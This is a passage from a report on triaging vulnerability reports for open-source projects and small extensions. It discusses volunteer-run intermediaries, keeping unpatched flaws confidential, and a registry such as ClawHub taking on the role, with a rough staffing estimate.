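An intermediary would receive reports, discard the false and duplicate ones, find the author and keep track of the deadline. Large projects need one because they get too many reports. OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, while some projects now get hundreds at a time. Small extensions need an intermediary because the person who finds a flaw often can't reach the author at all.

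An intermediary that depends on volunteers can run short of time, just as a maintainer can. The OpenJS Foundation assigns CVEs for many JavaScript projects, and most of the people who assess and fix flaws in that field are unpaid. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that the foundation paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give them a rest. No emergency came up during the break. The foundation still published 34 CVEs that September, its highest monthly total, all in the first half of the month.

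It also has to keep unpatched flaws secret. The founders of Akrites warn that each additional party that knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely. This is a good argument for one intermediary instead of many, but a single store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for attackers.

The registry is probably the best candidate to handle vulnerability reports for small extensions, because it already has an account for each publisher and a way to warn users. ClawHub currently tells people to report vulnerabilities to the publisher, so its operators would have to change that rule and hire someone to assess the reports. If 1,000 extensions each received one report a month, and each report took an hour to assess, the work would take 12,000 hours a year, or nearly seven full-time people. Most small extensions get far fewer reports, so one or two people might be enough to start with. Akrites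 plans to release its reporting platform as open-source software, so a registry would not have to build its own.

The author would still have to write or accept the fix. But if the author never replied, the registry could put a warning on the listing or stop new installations, which someone who had emailed the author couldn't do.
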